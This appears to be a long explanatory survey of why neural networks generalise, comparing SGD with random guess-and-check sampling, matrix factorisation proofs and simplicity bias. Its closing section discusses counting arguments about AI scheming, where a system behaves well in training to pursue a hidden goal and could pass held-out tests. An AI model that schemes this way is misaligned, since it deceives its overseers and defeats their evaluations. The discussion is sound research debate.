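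The number of parameters probably doesn't explain the effect of depth, even though it rose from 198 in the shallowest of these MNIST networks to 4,753 in the deepest. Widening LeNet added far more parameters and did no harm. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect to the architecture, because random guessing uses no optimiser and SGD follows a similar trend. The inference is reasonable, though SGD could also be getting worse for a different reason.

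Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful in general. Deep networks do very well with enough data, and Peleg and Hein suspect that deep networks found by guessing would too, but guessing is far too slow to test this. Pakman and colleagues found that depth had mixed effects on random sampling.

### Good solutions that SGD misses

SGD's bias towards solutions that generalise also has limits. When Peleg and Hein trained their narrowest networks on 400 images instead of a few dozen, the networks still fitted every training image and generalised much better. Any solution that fits the 400 images also fits each smaller set drawn from them, so even a network with a few hundred parameters must have solutions that fit the smaller set and generalise well. SGD doesn't find these solutions when trained on the smaller set alone.

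This isn't surprising, because the additional images contain information that a smaller set lacks, and no optimiser can be sure of making up for that. But SGD generalises better from the same few images when the network is wide, so the images evidently contain more information than SGD extracts with a narrow network. Peleg and Hein therefore ask whether an optimiser with a different bias could get similar results from small networks. If so, part of the advantage of large networks would come from how people train them.

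### What a few dozen examples can establish

Peleg and Hein's experiments are enough to reject the general claim that SGD does no better than a randomly guessed network that fits the training data, since one clear exception would refute it and they found several. SGD also beat guessing on the digits 3 and 5 and on two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For the digits 0 and 7, it did so with 4 and 32 training images as well as with 16.

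Tossing a coin for each test image would give 50% accuracy. Guessed networks reach 82.8%, so about 33 of the 46 percentage points by which SGD beats coin-tossing require no optimiser. On this task the architecture accounts for most of the generalisation, and SGD for most of the rest. The split could be quite different on other tasks, and Scherlis and Belrose stress that the original experiments used only very simple ones.

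The experiments also do not show which feature of SGD gives it an advantage. Peleg and Hein always trained with batches of two images, so either the gradient itself or the noise from such small batches could have helped.

Small training sets are also an unfavourable test of the volume hypothesis, because they eliminate few mediocre networks. A network with test accuracy q fits all n examples in a randomly drawn training set with probability qⁿ. Requiring a fit to 16 examples therefore increases the volume of networks with 96.3% accuracy, relative to those with 82.8% accuracy, by a factor of (0.963/0.828)¹⁶, or about 11. With 128 examples, the factor is about 250 million.

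If networks that generalise well are rare among random ones, 16 training examples may be too few for them to make up most of the random networks that fit, while a few hundred could be enough. Guessing wouldn't necessarily catch up with SGD, which also improves with more data, but Pakman and colleagues found that SGD's lead over random sampling generally shrank between 30 and 600 training examples.

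## Matrix factorisation, with proofs for wide and deep networks

Guess and check relies on random guesses, so it is too slow to test on very wide or very deep networks with realistic amounts of data. Alexander and colleagues therefore studied matrix factorisation, a model simple enough for proofs. They proved that guess and check becomes useless as the model gets wider, in cases where gradient descent still works, and that under narrower conditions it becomes almost perfect as the model gets deeper.

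### Recovering a matrix from a few measurements

The task is to recover an unknown matrix W* from fewer measurements than it has entries. Each measurement multiplies W* entry by entry with a known matrix Aᵢ and adds up the results, which we write as

yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, W*⟩.

If Aᵢ contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, the measurement reveals one entry of W*. This special case is called matrix completion.

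Recovery is possible only because W* has low rank. In a matrix of rank one, all the rows are multiples of one another. If the first row is (1, 2) and the second row starts with 3, its missing second entry must be 6. A matrix of rank r can be written as a sum of r rank-one matrices, but not fewer.

The model represents its guess as a product of d weight matrices,

W = W_d ⋯ W₂W₁,

which is a neural network of depth d with no activation function (the nonlinear step that usually follows each layer). The inner dimension k is the width. Alexander and colleagues always make k large enough for the product to equal any matrix of the right size, so nothing in the model forces W to have low rank. Some of their results also allow an activation function, such as tanh, between the layers.

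With n measurements, the training loss is

L_train(W) = (1/n) Σ (⟨Aᵢ, W⟩ − yᵢ)².

A matrix that fits every measurement also gives the right answer for any weighted sum of them. The generalisation loss therefore covers only the directions that the measurements miss:

L_gen(W) = (1/|B|) Σ (⟨A, W⟩ − ⟨A, W*⟩)², summed over the matrices A in B.

Here B is a set of perpendicular matrices of length one that span all the unmeasured directions (the length of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries). A 5 × 5 matrix with 15 independent measurements has 10 unmeasured directions. In matrix completion, L_gen is the mean squared error on the hidden entries.

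Training W directly, without factors, would be ordinary linear regression with one weight per entry. Gradient descent from zero would leave any part of W that the data don't determine at zero. In matrix completion, it would fill in every hidden entry with 0, so any better recovery has to come from the factorisation.

### Wide random products

For guess and check, Alexander and colleagues draw every weight independently from a symmetric distribution, such as a normal one. They scale it as in Kaiming initialisation, so that the typical size of W doesn't depend on the width. A draw fits if its training loss is below a threshold ε_train. Their first theorem says that for any fixed thresholds, as k grows,

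P(L_gen < ε_gen given L_train < ε_train) − P(L_gen < ε_gen) → 0.

In a very wide network, a guess that fits the measurements is therefore no more likely to generalise than a single random draw that ignores them. With a normal prior, the difference is at most of order 1/√k.

The reason is easiest to see in a 2 × 2 product W of depth two, where each entry is a sum of k products of random weights. If k were 1, W would have rank one, and three of its entries would determine the fourth. With k = 1,000, the central limit theorem makes the four entries nearly normal and nearly independent, so three of them give almost no information about the fourth.

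The general proof treats each column of W as the output of a neural network for a different input. Known results on wide random networks imply that these outputs become normal. The theorem also assumes an anti-symmetric activation, meaning σ(−x) = −σ(x), which makes the columns uncorrelated. In the limit, W is a matrix of independent normal entries with equal variance, so its components along perpendicular directions are independent. Fitting the measured directions therefore doesn't change the distribution of the unmeasured ones.

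Tanh and the identity (no activation) are anti-symmetric, but the ReLU isn't. At depth two, entries in the same row of a very wide ReLU product have a correlation of about 0.32, because the hidden units never output negative values. The measured entries would therefore give some information about the unmeasured ones. But this is only a preference for rows with similar entries, which may not suit a low-rank target.

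Width did not harm random sampling this way in the image classifiers studied by Peleg and Hein and by Pakman and colleagues. Those networks presumably keep an architectural bias at large width, whereas a wide linear product loses its bias entirely.

### Gradient descent from small weights

For the other half of the comparison, Soltanolkotabi, Stöger and Xie (2023) proved in *Implicit Balancing and Regularization* that gradient descent on a linear product of depth two recovers W* if the random starting weights are small enough. This holds for any sufficient width, even though the training loss may have infinitely many global minima with arbitrarily large test error.

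The measurements must satisfy a restricted isometry property, which means that for every matrix M of sufficiently low rank, the sum of its squared measurements is within a factor of 1 ± δ of its squared length. Two different matrices of rank r then can't give the same measurements, because their difference has rank at most 2r and nonzero length. Random measurements have this property with high probability if there are enough of them. The number needed depends on the size, rank and singular values of W*, but not on the width of the model.

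The error of the recovered matrix is at most of order α^(3/5), where α is the scale of the starting weights. Making the starting weights 1,000 times smaller therefore lowers this limit by a factor of about 63. Alexander and colleagues believe that this result and the theorem on wide products together give the first formal proof that guess and check can generalise worse than gradient descent. The proof covers only linear products of depth two, because they had no comparable guarantee for gradient descent in other cases.

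The comparison also uses different weight distributions for the two methods. The guarantee for gradient descent requires the variance of the starting weights to shrink at least as fast as k^(−13.5) as the width k grows, so doubling the width means dividing the variance by more than 11,000. The theorem on guess and check keeps the variance fixed.

A much narrower prior would change the result for guess and check. If we fix the width and a small threshold, then keep narrowing the prior, nearly all the draws that still fit will have weights close to the smallest that can fit. For a product of two matrices, the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce W is proportional to W's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. The singular values are the factors by which W stretches a set of perpendicular directions, and the rank is the number that aren't zero. Minimising the nuclear norm is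 a standard way to recover low-rank matrices, so guess and check with a narrow enough prior would often succeed too, though far too slowly to be practical, as in linear regression.

### Why gradient descent favours low rank

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues studied this preference in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), using symmetric 50 × 50 matrices. In one experiment, they took 300 measurements of a rank-two target, fewer than the 1,275 free entries in a symmetric matrix of that size. Gradient descent on a full-width factorisation recovered the target well when it started near zero and took small steps. Gradient descent on the matrix itself also fitted the measurements but recovered the target poorly. The researchers conjectured that gradient descent on the factorisation finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm in the limit where the step size and starting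 point approach zero. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ.

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, explained how the preference for low rank arises during training. In a product of depth d, with infinitesimal steps and layers of matching size at the start, each singular value s changes at the rate

ds/dt = d · s^(2 − 2/d) · g,

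where g measures how strongly the loss pulls on that singular value. At depth one, the size of s makes no difference. At depth two, a singular value of 0.01 grows 10 times as fast as one of 0.001 under the same pull, and at depth three it grows about 22 times as fast. A few singular values therefore become large while the rest hardly move.

A small starting value gives the singular values time to separate. If two of them start at α and grow as e^(2t) and e^t, the second has reached √α when the first reaches 1. That is 0.1 if α is 0.01, and 0.001 if α is one in a million. *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* (2025) reports the same pattern in matrix completion experiments, where starting closer to zero made the singular values fall off faster, though the solutions had only approximately low rank.

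The nuclear norm conjecture turned out to be wrong in general. When Arora and colleagues gave their models many entries of a 100 × 100 matrix, gradient descent approached the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which was also the true matrix. With fewer entries, its solutions had a higher nuclear norm than the minimum-norm solution but a lower effective rank (a continuous version of rank), and were closer to the true matrix. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, constructed counterexamples to the conjecture. They argued that, from an infinitesimal initialisation, training at depth two is equivalent to a greedy search that raises the rank one step at a time.

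*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) rules out every other norm as well, using a 2 × 2 example. The top-right and bottom-left entries are 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry x is hidden. The nuclear norm of a solution is √(x² + 4), which is smallest at x = 0, where both singular values are 1. At x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the matrix is much closer to rank one. A low effective rank therefore requires a large x, which rules out a small norm.

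Under the same assumptions about steps and starting weights, training can't change the sign of the determinant of W. Every exact solution has determinant −1, but half of all random starts have a positive determinant. From such a start, the two entries that should be 1 approach 1 and the bottom-right entry approaches 0. The determinant can stay positive only if x times the bottom-right entry remains larger than about 1, so the absolute value of x must grow without limit. By the time the sum of squared errors has fallen to 0.0002, it is at least about 70. So every norm of W goes to infinity while its effective rank falls towards one.

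This preference can conflict with explicit regularisation. Weight decay on the two factors penalises the nuclear norm, so it favours x = 0 among the exact solutions.

*Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion* (Cohen, Menon and Veraszto, 2022) proposes that the preference for low rank is a preference for large volume. It measures distances between product matrices with a geometry that depends on the architecture, in which distances are longer where training moves W more slowly. Small singular values move slowly, so regions near low-rank matrices have a large volume by this measure. The volume hypothesis uses a different measure of volume, which depends on the prior.

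### Deep random products

Deep products of random matrices can tend towards low rank without any training. For their second theorem, Alexander and colleagues used linear products with normally distributed weights, rescaled each product to length one, and took a rank-one target of the same length. Suppose the measurements satisfy the restricted isometry property for matrices of rank two. Then a guess that fits them has a generalisation loss below a constant times the training threshold, except with probability of order 1/d, where d is the depth. Guess and check therefore almost always generalises when the product is deep enough.

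The proof relies on each random layer stretching some directions more than others. These differences multiply from layer to layer, so the ratio of the product's largest singular value to the others grows exponentially with depth, and W gets close to rank one. The exception of order 1/d comes mainly from cases where the first or last layer almost cancels the dominant direction.

If W is close to rank one, then W − W* is close to a matrix of rank at most two. The measurements approximately preserve the length of such matrices, so W can fit the measurements only if it is close to W*. The chance of a fit doesn't vanish as the depth grows, because the random products are spread evenly over all rank-one matrices of length one, including those near W*.

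The depth required increases sharply with width. Under a standard formula for products of square matrices with normally distributed entries, the ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest grows on average by about 15% per layer at width 5, but only 0.5% at width 100. Reaching a ratio of 100 therefore takes about 33 layers at width 5 and about 900 at width 100. Both theorems can therefore hold for the same family of models. As Alexander and colleagues put it, the volume hypothesis fails when the width is large compared with the depth and holds when the depth is large compared with the width.

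In this example, volume makes gradient descent unnecessary, but the conditions suit guess and check unusually well. The prior produces matrices with the target's exact length, and the target has the rank that deep random products tend to have. The first theorem doesn't include the rescaling, so the two theorems use different priors. Rescaling alone wouldn't make a wide product of fixed depth generalise, because an exact fit would give the unmeasured part of W the right length but a random direction.

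### Experiments on 5 × 5 matrices

Alexander and colleagues tested both predictions on 5 × 5 targets of rank one and length one, with 15 random measurements and eight trials per setting. The width experiments used products of depth two and 100 million random draws per trial. Guess and check got worse as the width increased, until it did no better than a single random draw, while gradient descent generalised well at every width. Results were similar with tanh and with the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative signals instead of removing them and lies outside the theorem, although gradient descent did less well with the leaky ReLU. Ordinary ReLUs set so many entries to zero that guessing would have taken too many draws.

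In this set-up, chance performance is worse than that of a matrix of zeros. For a linear product, a single draw from the normal prior has an expected generalisation loss of 0.24, while the zero matrix has a loss of 0.04. The extra 0.2 comes from the random values that W takes in the unmeasured directions.

The width experiments used a loose definition of fitting. A draw counted as fitting if its training loss was below 0.02, but a matrix of zeros has an expected training loss of only 0.04. A guess could pass with half the squared error of a model that had learned nothing. The first theorem covers any fixed threshold, but the width needed may increase as the threshold shrinks, so the theorem doesn't rule out guess and check generalising well at every width if the threshold is small enough for that width. Alexander and colleagues ruled this out only for square linear products of depth two with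 a normal prior and a target of all zeros. Their general theorems also contain unspecified constants, so we can't use them to calculate how wide or deep a real model would have to be.

The depth experiments used a fixed width of five, a lower threshold of 0.0035 and a billion draws per trial. Guess and check improved as the depth rose from two to ten, approaching the performance of gradient descent. The improvement also appeared without the rescaling, in matrix completion, and with a uniform prior. Peleg and Hein found the opposite for image classifiers, but they had no reason to expect their image tasks to match what deep random networks tend to compute as closely as a rank-one target does.

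Alexander and colleagues also tried targets of rank two, with 22 measurements. As before, guess and check improved with depth, but gradient descent generalised less well in the deeper products. It had found matrices that fitted the measurements but had a lower effective rank than the target.

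## How often random networks compute simple functions

Products of many random matrices can come close to rank one without training. Similarly, a neural network with randomly drawn parameters is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one. This simplicity bias could explain why good solutions fill so much of parameter space on tasks where the correct function is simple.

### Counting functions and counting parameters

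Functions of seven inputs, each 0 or 1, are a convenient small case. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Nearly all of them are patternless. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ descriptions are shorter than 100 bits, so at most one function in about 268 million can be described in under 100 bits.

Suppose the training data fix the outputs for 64 of the 128 input combinations. Then 2⁶⁴ functions fit the data, and exactly half of them give the right answer for any given unseen combination. A function picked uniformly from this set would do no better than random guessing on new inputs, however simple the true function was.

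Guess and check draws parameters, though, and many parameter settings give the same function. The parameter-function map takes each setting θ to the function f_θ that the network computes with it. The probability P(f) of a function f is the share of random settings that map to f, and it can differ enormously between functions.

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* explains the effect with computer programs. Suppose a computer reads a string of 100 random bits and ignores everything after the first end marker. A program that needs 10 bits, including its marker, leaves the other 90 free, so about one string in 1,000 runs it. Only about one string in 10¹⁵ runs a given 50-bit program. Each short program is therefore much more likely than each long one, even though all strings are equally likely. This advantage would disappear if the program were drawn from a list containing each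 valid program only once. Something similar happens in a neural network when a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, because its incoming weights can then take any values without changing the output.

### Random networks with seven binary inputs

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured these probabilities directly. Their network had seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs, and they checked that it could compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions of these inputs. They then sampled up to 10 billion parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared.

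If all functions had been equally likely, the sample would almost certainly not have contained any function twice. Instead, some functions appeared again and again. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to

1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (89r),

which is about 1.1% for the most common function and 0.001% for the thousandth. If this formula held for all the functions, the probabilities would span about 39 orders of magnitude. A sample of 10 billion can only confirm roughly the first ten, so the rest is extrapolation. Normal and uniform priors with various spreads gave nearly the same curve.

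Valle Pérez and colleagues measured each function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs as a string and calculating the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is based on how well a compression algorithm can shorten it. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 scores low, and one made by tossing a coin scores high. All the common functions had low complexity. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

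They had expected this pattern from earlier work on random inputs to many kinds of map, which gives the bound

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) approximates the length of the shortest program that produces f, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The theory predicts the form of the bias if there is one, but it doesn't prove that neural networks are biased, so the experiment was needed. The bound is only an upper limit, so some simple functions can still be rare.

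The bias also appeared in a four-layer convolutional network that assigned labels to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. More probable labellings had lower critical sample ratios, the measure of complexity that Arpit and colleagues had used. But simplicity bias helps only if the correct function is simple. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the seven-input network on more complex target functions, its test error was higher.

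### Weakening the bias

These results show that random networks are biased towards simple functions and that trained networks generalise on simple targets, but some other property of the networks could explain the generalisation. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) therefore varied the strength of the bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They used tanh units rather than ReLU units, for which the size of the random weights hardly changes the bias. Tanh networks become chaotic when the random weights are large. Small differences between inputs then grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs can receive unrelated outputs.

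Their network had ten layers of width 40 and again took seven binary inputs. They set σ_w, the standard deviation that controls the size of the initial weights, to values from 1 to 8. For each setting they trained 1,000 networks with a variant of SGD until the networks fitted 64 of the 128 input combinations, then tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 8 generalised much worse than those with σ_w = 1. The networks with σ_w = 8 typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the most common function at σ_w = 1 was typically simpler. On very complex targets, both generalised badly.

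The chaotic network still had a strong simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimated that its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This wasn't enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each of them has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), together they have a probability proportional to

2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

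With α = 1, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. With α = 0.8, a single function of complexity 20 is about 10²⁴ times as likely as a single function of complexity 120. But there are so many more functions of complexity 120 that a random network is about a million times as likely to compute one of them as to compute one of complexity 20. The prior at σ_w = 1 was close to the balanced case, and the prior at σ_w = 8 strongly favoured complex functions.

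The difference was just as clear after training. In one experiment with 100 training examples, Mingard and colleagues found no solution with complexity below about 70 among 10,000 samples at σ_w = 8, and none above about 70 at σ_w = 1. They also discarded every solution above a chosen complexity. Lowering that limit towards the target's complexity hardly changed the error at σ_w = 1, because the network rarely found complex solutions.

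They also predicted, without running SGD, how complex the trained networks would be. A function with error ε fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. For each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five functions closest to the target and multiplied the average by the prior probability of that level. The results matched the main features of the distribution that SGD produced, for both values of σ_w and for several targets and training set sizes.

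Like SGD, sampling would evidently have done badly at σ_w = 8, because the prediction, which used only the prior and the data, also gave overly complex solutions there. Without that prediction, SGD's poor results could be explained as a training problem, since σ_w also sets the size of the weights from which SGD starts, and Das and colleagues found that large starting weights can harm generalisation in a ResNet.

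The evidence from images is weaker. Networks with hidden layers of width 200 generalised worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as σ_w or depth increased, and random networks with larger σ_w produced more complex labellings of MNIST images. But these networks were too large for Mingard and colleagues to repeat the prediction, so the experiments don't separate the effect of the prior from that of the starting point.

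### Comparing SGD with random sampling

Explaining SGD's success by the prior requires SGD to reach functions about as often as random sampling does. Valle Pérez and colleagues simply assumed that SGD samples the solutions close to uniformly. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by estimating two probabilities for the same function f and training set S:

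P_SGD(f|S), the probability that SGD ends at f, and

P_B(f|S), the probability that a random network computes f, given that it fits S.

They identified each function by the labels it gave to a small test set, usually of 100 examples. With two classes, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of labels for 100 examples. To estimate P_SGD, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts and counted how often each set of labels appeared. They stopped training each network when it first fitted the training set.

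Guess and check would have been infeasible with 10,000 training images, so they estimated P_B with a Gaussian process. In an infinitely wide random network, the outputs for any set of images have a joint normal distribution, whose covariances can be calculated from the architecture and the images. They could then condition on the training labels with a calculation much like the one that shows gradient descent and sampling agree exactly in linear regression.

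The main experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained to separate odd from even MNIST digits. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The two methods had 913 sets of test labels in common, which accounted for 97.7% of SGD's runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process's samples. The two methods' probabilities for the most common sets usually differed by less than a factor of 10.

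That agreement is less surprising than it might seem with about 10³⁰ possible sets of labels. Only about 167,000 of them have three or fewer errors, so any two accurate classifiers will mostly produce labels from this group. If the same few images are hard for both to classify, they will often make the same mistakes. Still, the probabilities also matched within this group, which accuracy alone doesn't guarantee.

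Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations on pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar measurements of the ionosphere, using convolutional and recurrent networks as well as fully connected ones. The agreement improved as the number of MNIST training images rose from 1,000 to 20,000. This fits Pakman and colleagues' finding that SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrinks with more data.

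Training settings still affected the error. With the Adam optimiser and the usual classification loss, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the MNIST error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Using steps four times as large with the bigger batches lowered it to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order, because a network with a 3% error has already avoided serious overfitting. But for anyone trying to improve a working classifier, doubling the error is a large effect.

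SGD and the Gaussian process no longer agreed closely when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. SGD's average error was then 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process's samples but only 24.3% of SGD's runs. SGD also found many improbable functions, which made its error higher. Mingard and colleagues suggest that label noise weakens the bias in the volumes, so other features of the training process have more influence on which function SGD finds.

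Pakman and colleagues object that the comparison rests on strong assumptions, such as infinite width, and so doesn't directly apply to practical networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues had found that Gaussian processes approximate the probabilities of finite random networks well, which partly answers the objection. But Mingard and colleagues mention a study that sampled finite networks by Monte Carlo methods and found larger differences from SGD.

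In the main experiment, the Gaussian process also differed from guess and check in that its outputs on the training images had to match the labels as target values of +1 and −1. Guess and check accepts any output with the right sign, however close to zero. Peleg and Hein's guessed networks could therefore have boundaries very close to the training images, which may be one reason they found a much larger gap between sampling and SGD. Their training sets were also far smaller.

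### A bound for guess and check

How well should a random solution generalise if simple functions are common? As before, let p be the share of random networks that classify every possible input correctly. Guess and check stops no later than the first such network, which appears after 1/p guesses on average. In effect, it chooses from a list of about 1/p networks that doesn't depend on the training data.

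If the list contains N networks, the probability that any of them fits n training examples despite a test error above ε is at most N(1 − ε)ⁿ, and therefore at most N e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ, with N = 1/p, gives an error limit of

ε = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / n,

which holds with probability of about 1 − δ.

For example, if p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, n is 10,000 and δ is 1%, then ln(1/p) is 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6, so the error is at most about 0.74%. Fewer than one draw in 10³⁰ computes the correct function, but 10,000 examples eliminate nearly all the alternatives that guess and check would try first.

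The derivation needs a small correction because the first correct network may come later than average. The full theorem in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* replaces ln(1/δ) with 3 ln(2/δ), which raises the error limit to 0.85%. Comparing volumes directly avoids this correction, since the limit given for small image classifiers, (1 − ε)ⁿ/p, is 1% at ε = 0.74%, as before. In the same example, networks with more than 5% error make up less than 10⁻¹⁹⁰ of the fitting volume on average.

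The bound that Wilson uses to explain generalisation would give a limit of about 6% here. Because the bound also applies to solutions that make training errors, its limit falls only as 1/√n.

### When a narrow network can compute the answer

A probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is too small to measure by drawing random networks and counting. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* instead proves a lower bound on p, assuming that some narrow network, called the teacher, gives the correct labels. Each weight is equally likely to take any of Q values, including zero, and units output zero when their input is zero.

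Take a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of k units and no biases, and suppose the teacher has only k* hidden units. The larger network computes the same function if k* of its units copy the teacher's weights and all its other units have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of those other units don't matter. This fixes dk* + k weights, so

p ≥ Q^−(dk* + k).

With 20 inputs, a teacher with three hidden units and three possible values per weight, the error limits for 10,000 training examples and δ = 1% are:

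| Hidden units | Weights | Weights that must match | Limit from the teacher | Limit from counting all weight settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,100 | 160 | 1.8% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 1,060 | 11.7% | None |
| 10,000 | 210,000 | 10,060 | None | None |

The last column treats every weight setting as a separate candidate, even though many settings compute the same function. Allowing for this gives a much better guarantee, but it still weakens as the network gets wider, because every unused unit has to be switched off.

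In deeper networks, an unused unit has several outgoing weights that must all be zero, so extra width reduces the chance of computing a simple function more than it does in shallower networks. The reduction is smaller if each unit has an adjustable multiplier, as with batch normalisation, because setting that multiplier to zero switches off the whole unit. The proof extends to convolutional networks, where the number of channels replaces the number of units.

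The assumption about the teacher is hard to check. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the limit would match the network's error of about 25% if a teacher with about 159,000 parameters could classify the images perfectly. Nobody knows whether such a teacher exists. Even if it does, training might not find it, since small networks are often hard to fit.

These guarantees are compatible with the failure of guess and check in wide matrix factorisation. The theorem behind that failure applies when the width grows while the number of measurements stays fixed, and the limit in the table also disappears under those conditions. The two models also differ in how easily units go unused. A weight with three possible values is zero a third of the time, however wide the network is, but a normally distributed weight is practically never exactly zero. The wide matrix product therefore adds up small contributions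 from all its units, which removes any bias towards low rank.

Wide networks may still generalise well without a guarantee, because p may be much larger than its lower limit. Valle Pérez and colleagues expected that once a network could compute all the functions, adding parameters would have little effect on the probability of each one. Peleg and Hein found that extra width hardly changed the accuracy of guessed networks.

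### Random solutions to noisy data

No narrow teacher can match training labels that contain random errors, so a network that fits them has to memorise the errors. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves that this overfitting is tempered in deep networks with binary weights, meaning that the test error stays above the best achievable level even with unlimited data, but remains better than guessing. The result holds both for the smallest network that fits the noisy labels and for a randomly drawn network that fits them.

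A related bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues use shows roughly why the damage is limited. For large training sets, it gives

average test error ≤ 1 − P(fit)^(1/n),

where P(fit) is the probability that a random network fits all n labels. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong. Recording which ones takes about 0.47 bits per example, so if memorising them is no harder than that, P(fit) is about 2^(−0.47n). The limit is then 28%, measured on test labels with the same noise, where the best possible error is 10%. More data doesn't lower this limit, because every additional example brings more noise to memorise.

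Even if most random networks compute simple functions, random sampling doesn't remove the need for explicit regularisation when labels are noisy. A network that must fit the training data perfectly has to use some of its parameters to fit the wrong labels.

### Does simplicity bias explain volume?

Pakman and colleagues think simplicity bias causes the large volume of good solutions, and this view fits these results well. They also interpret guess and check as a search through an effective class of about 1/p functions, which is how the bound above works.

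Simplicity bias doesn't always give good solutions a large volume, though. The chaotic networks in Mingard and colleagues' 2025 experiments were strongly biased towards simple functions but still generalised badly, because so many complex functions fitted the data. For the volume hypothesis to hold, the bias must be strong enough to outweigh the number of complex functions, and the target must be one that the architecture is likely to compute.

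The bias also depends on how complexity is measured. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that different measures broadly agreed but captured different regularities, and they left open which measures best capture those in real data. Calling a function simple therefore doesn't tell us exactly how probable it is. The bounds avoid this problem because they use p itself.

### Overfitting as a counterexample to counting arguments

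The difference between counting functions and measuring volume matters in a debate about AI risk. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a 2026 post, describes a type of argument in which, if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Joe Carlsmith used such an argument in a report on scheming, where an AI system behaves well during training to serve a hidden goal. The argument is that many different goals could motivate scheming, while only fairly specific goals would make a system behave well without it, so training should produce a schemer, other things being equal.

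Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks always overfit. Their example is a network learning to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions fit the training data. The share of these with even 50% test accuracy was too small for their software to calculate, yet in practice networks trained on this task generalise.

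They blame the principle of indifference, the rule of giving all outcomes equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. For example, we could divide a die's outcomes into its six faces or into the infinitely many orientations it can have in the air, even though it almost never comes to rest on a corner.

Several commenters replied that the essay should have counted parameter settings, not functions. They argued that more settings produce a given simple function than a given complicated one, so counting settings would lead us to expect that networks will generalise. One commenter argued that the counting argument and the simplicity argument are equivalent, because a shorter specification leaves more bits free, as in the example of the 100-bit programs. On this view, the overfitting example refutes only arguments that give every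 function the same weight.

Another commenter replied by asking why the number of goals still matters if simplicity determines the weight each goal gets. A million unlikely goals can have less total probability than one likely goal. The answer was that one can multiply the number of goals by their probabilities, which is correct but requires knowing the probabilities. Mingard and colleagues' seven-input networks show how much the probabilities matter, since a moderate change in the prior was enough to make complex functions dominate. Their chaotic networks also show that good generalisation depends partly on how people set up the networks, so it isn't a property of neural networks in general.

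Belrose and Pope also offer a parody of the claim that schemers are simpler. They argue that an overfitted network could output a constant everywhere outside its training set, so it should be simpler than a network that generalises. This parody is less convincing than the first, because the overfitted network must still store the answers in its training set. Storing 992 separate sums at about 14.3 bits each takes roughly 14,000 bits, whereas a short program can add any two numbers.

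The analogy between overfitting and scheming has another weakness. An overfitted network gives wrong answers on held-out examples, so researchers can see how often training produces one. As one commenter pointed out, a capable schemer would answer those examples correctly. The success of neural networks on test data is therefore strong evidence against overfitting but much weaker evidence against scheming.

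The discussion also mentions an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on a video game in which the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training episodes fixed this. Many strange rules would also have fitted the new episodes, but the agent learned the intended one, as simplicity bias would predict. A commenter replied that this agent was far too limited to scheme, so the result doesn't show which goals a more capable system would learn.

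## Estimating how many networks fit the data and how well they generalise

Guess and check is impractical beyond a few dozen images on most tasks, so it can't show whether random solutions catch up with SGD as the training set grows. Two groups have used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics, to study larger training sets, and their results seem to conflict. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, found that typical networks that fit the data generalise as well as SGD-trained ones or better. Pakman and colleagues found that such networks generalise worse than SGD-trained ones, but the difference usually shrinks as the training set grows.

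### A random walk through the possible accuracies

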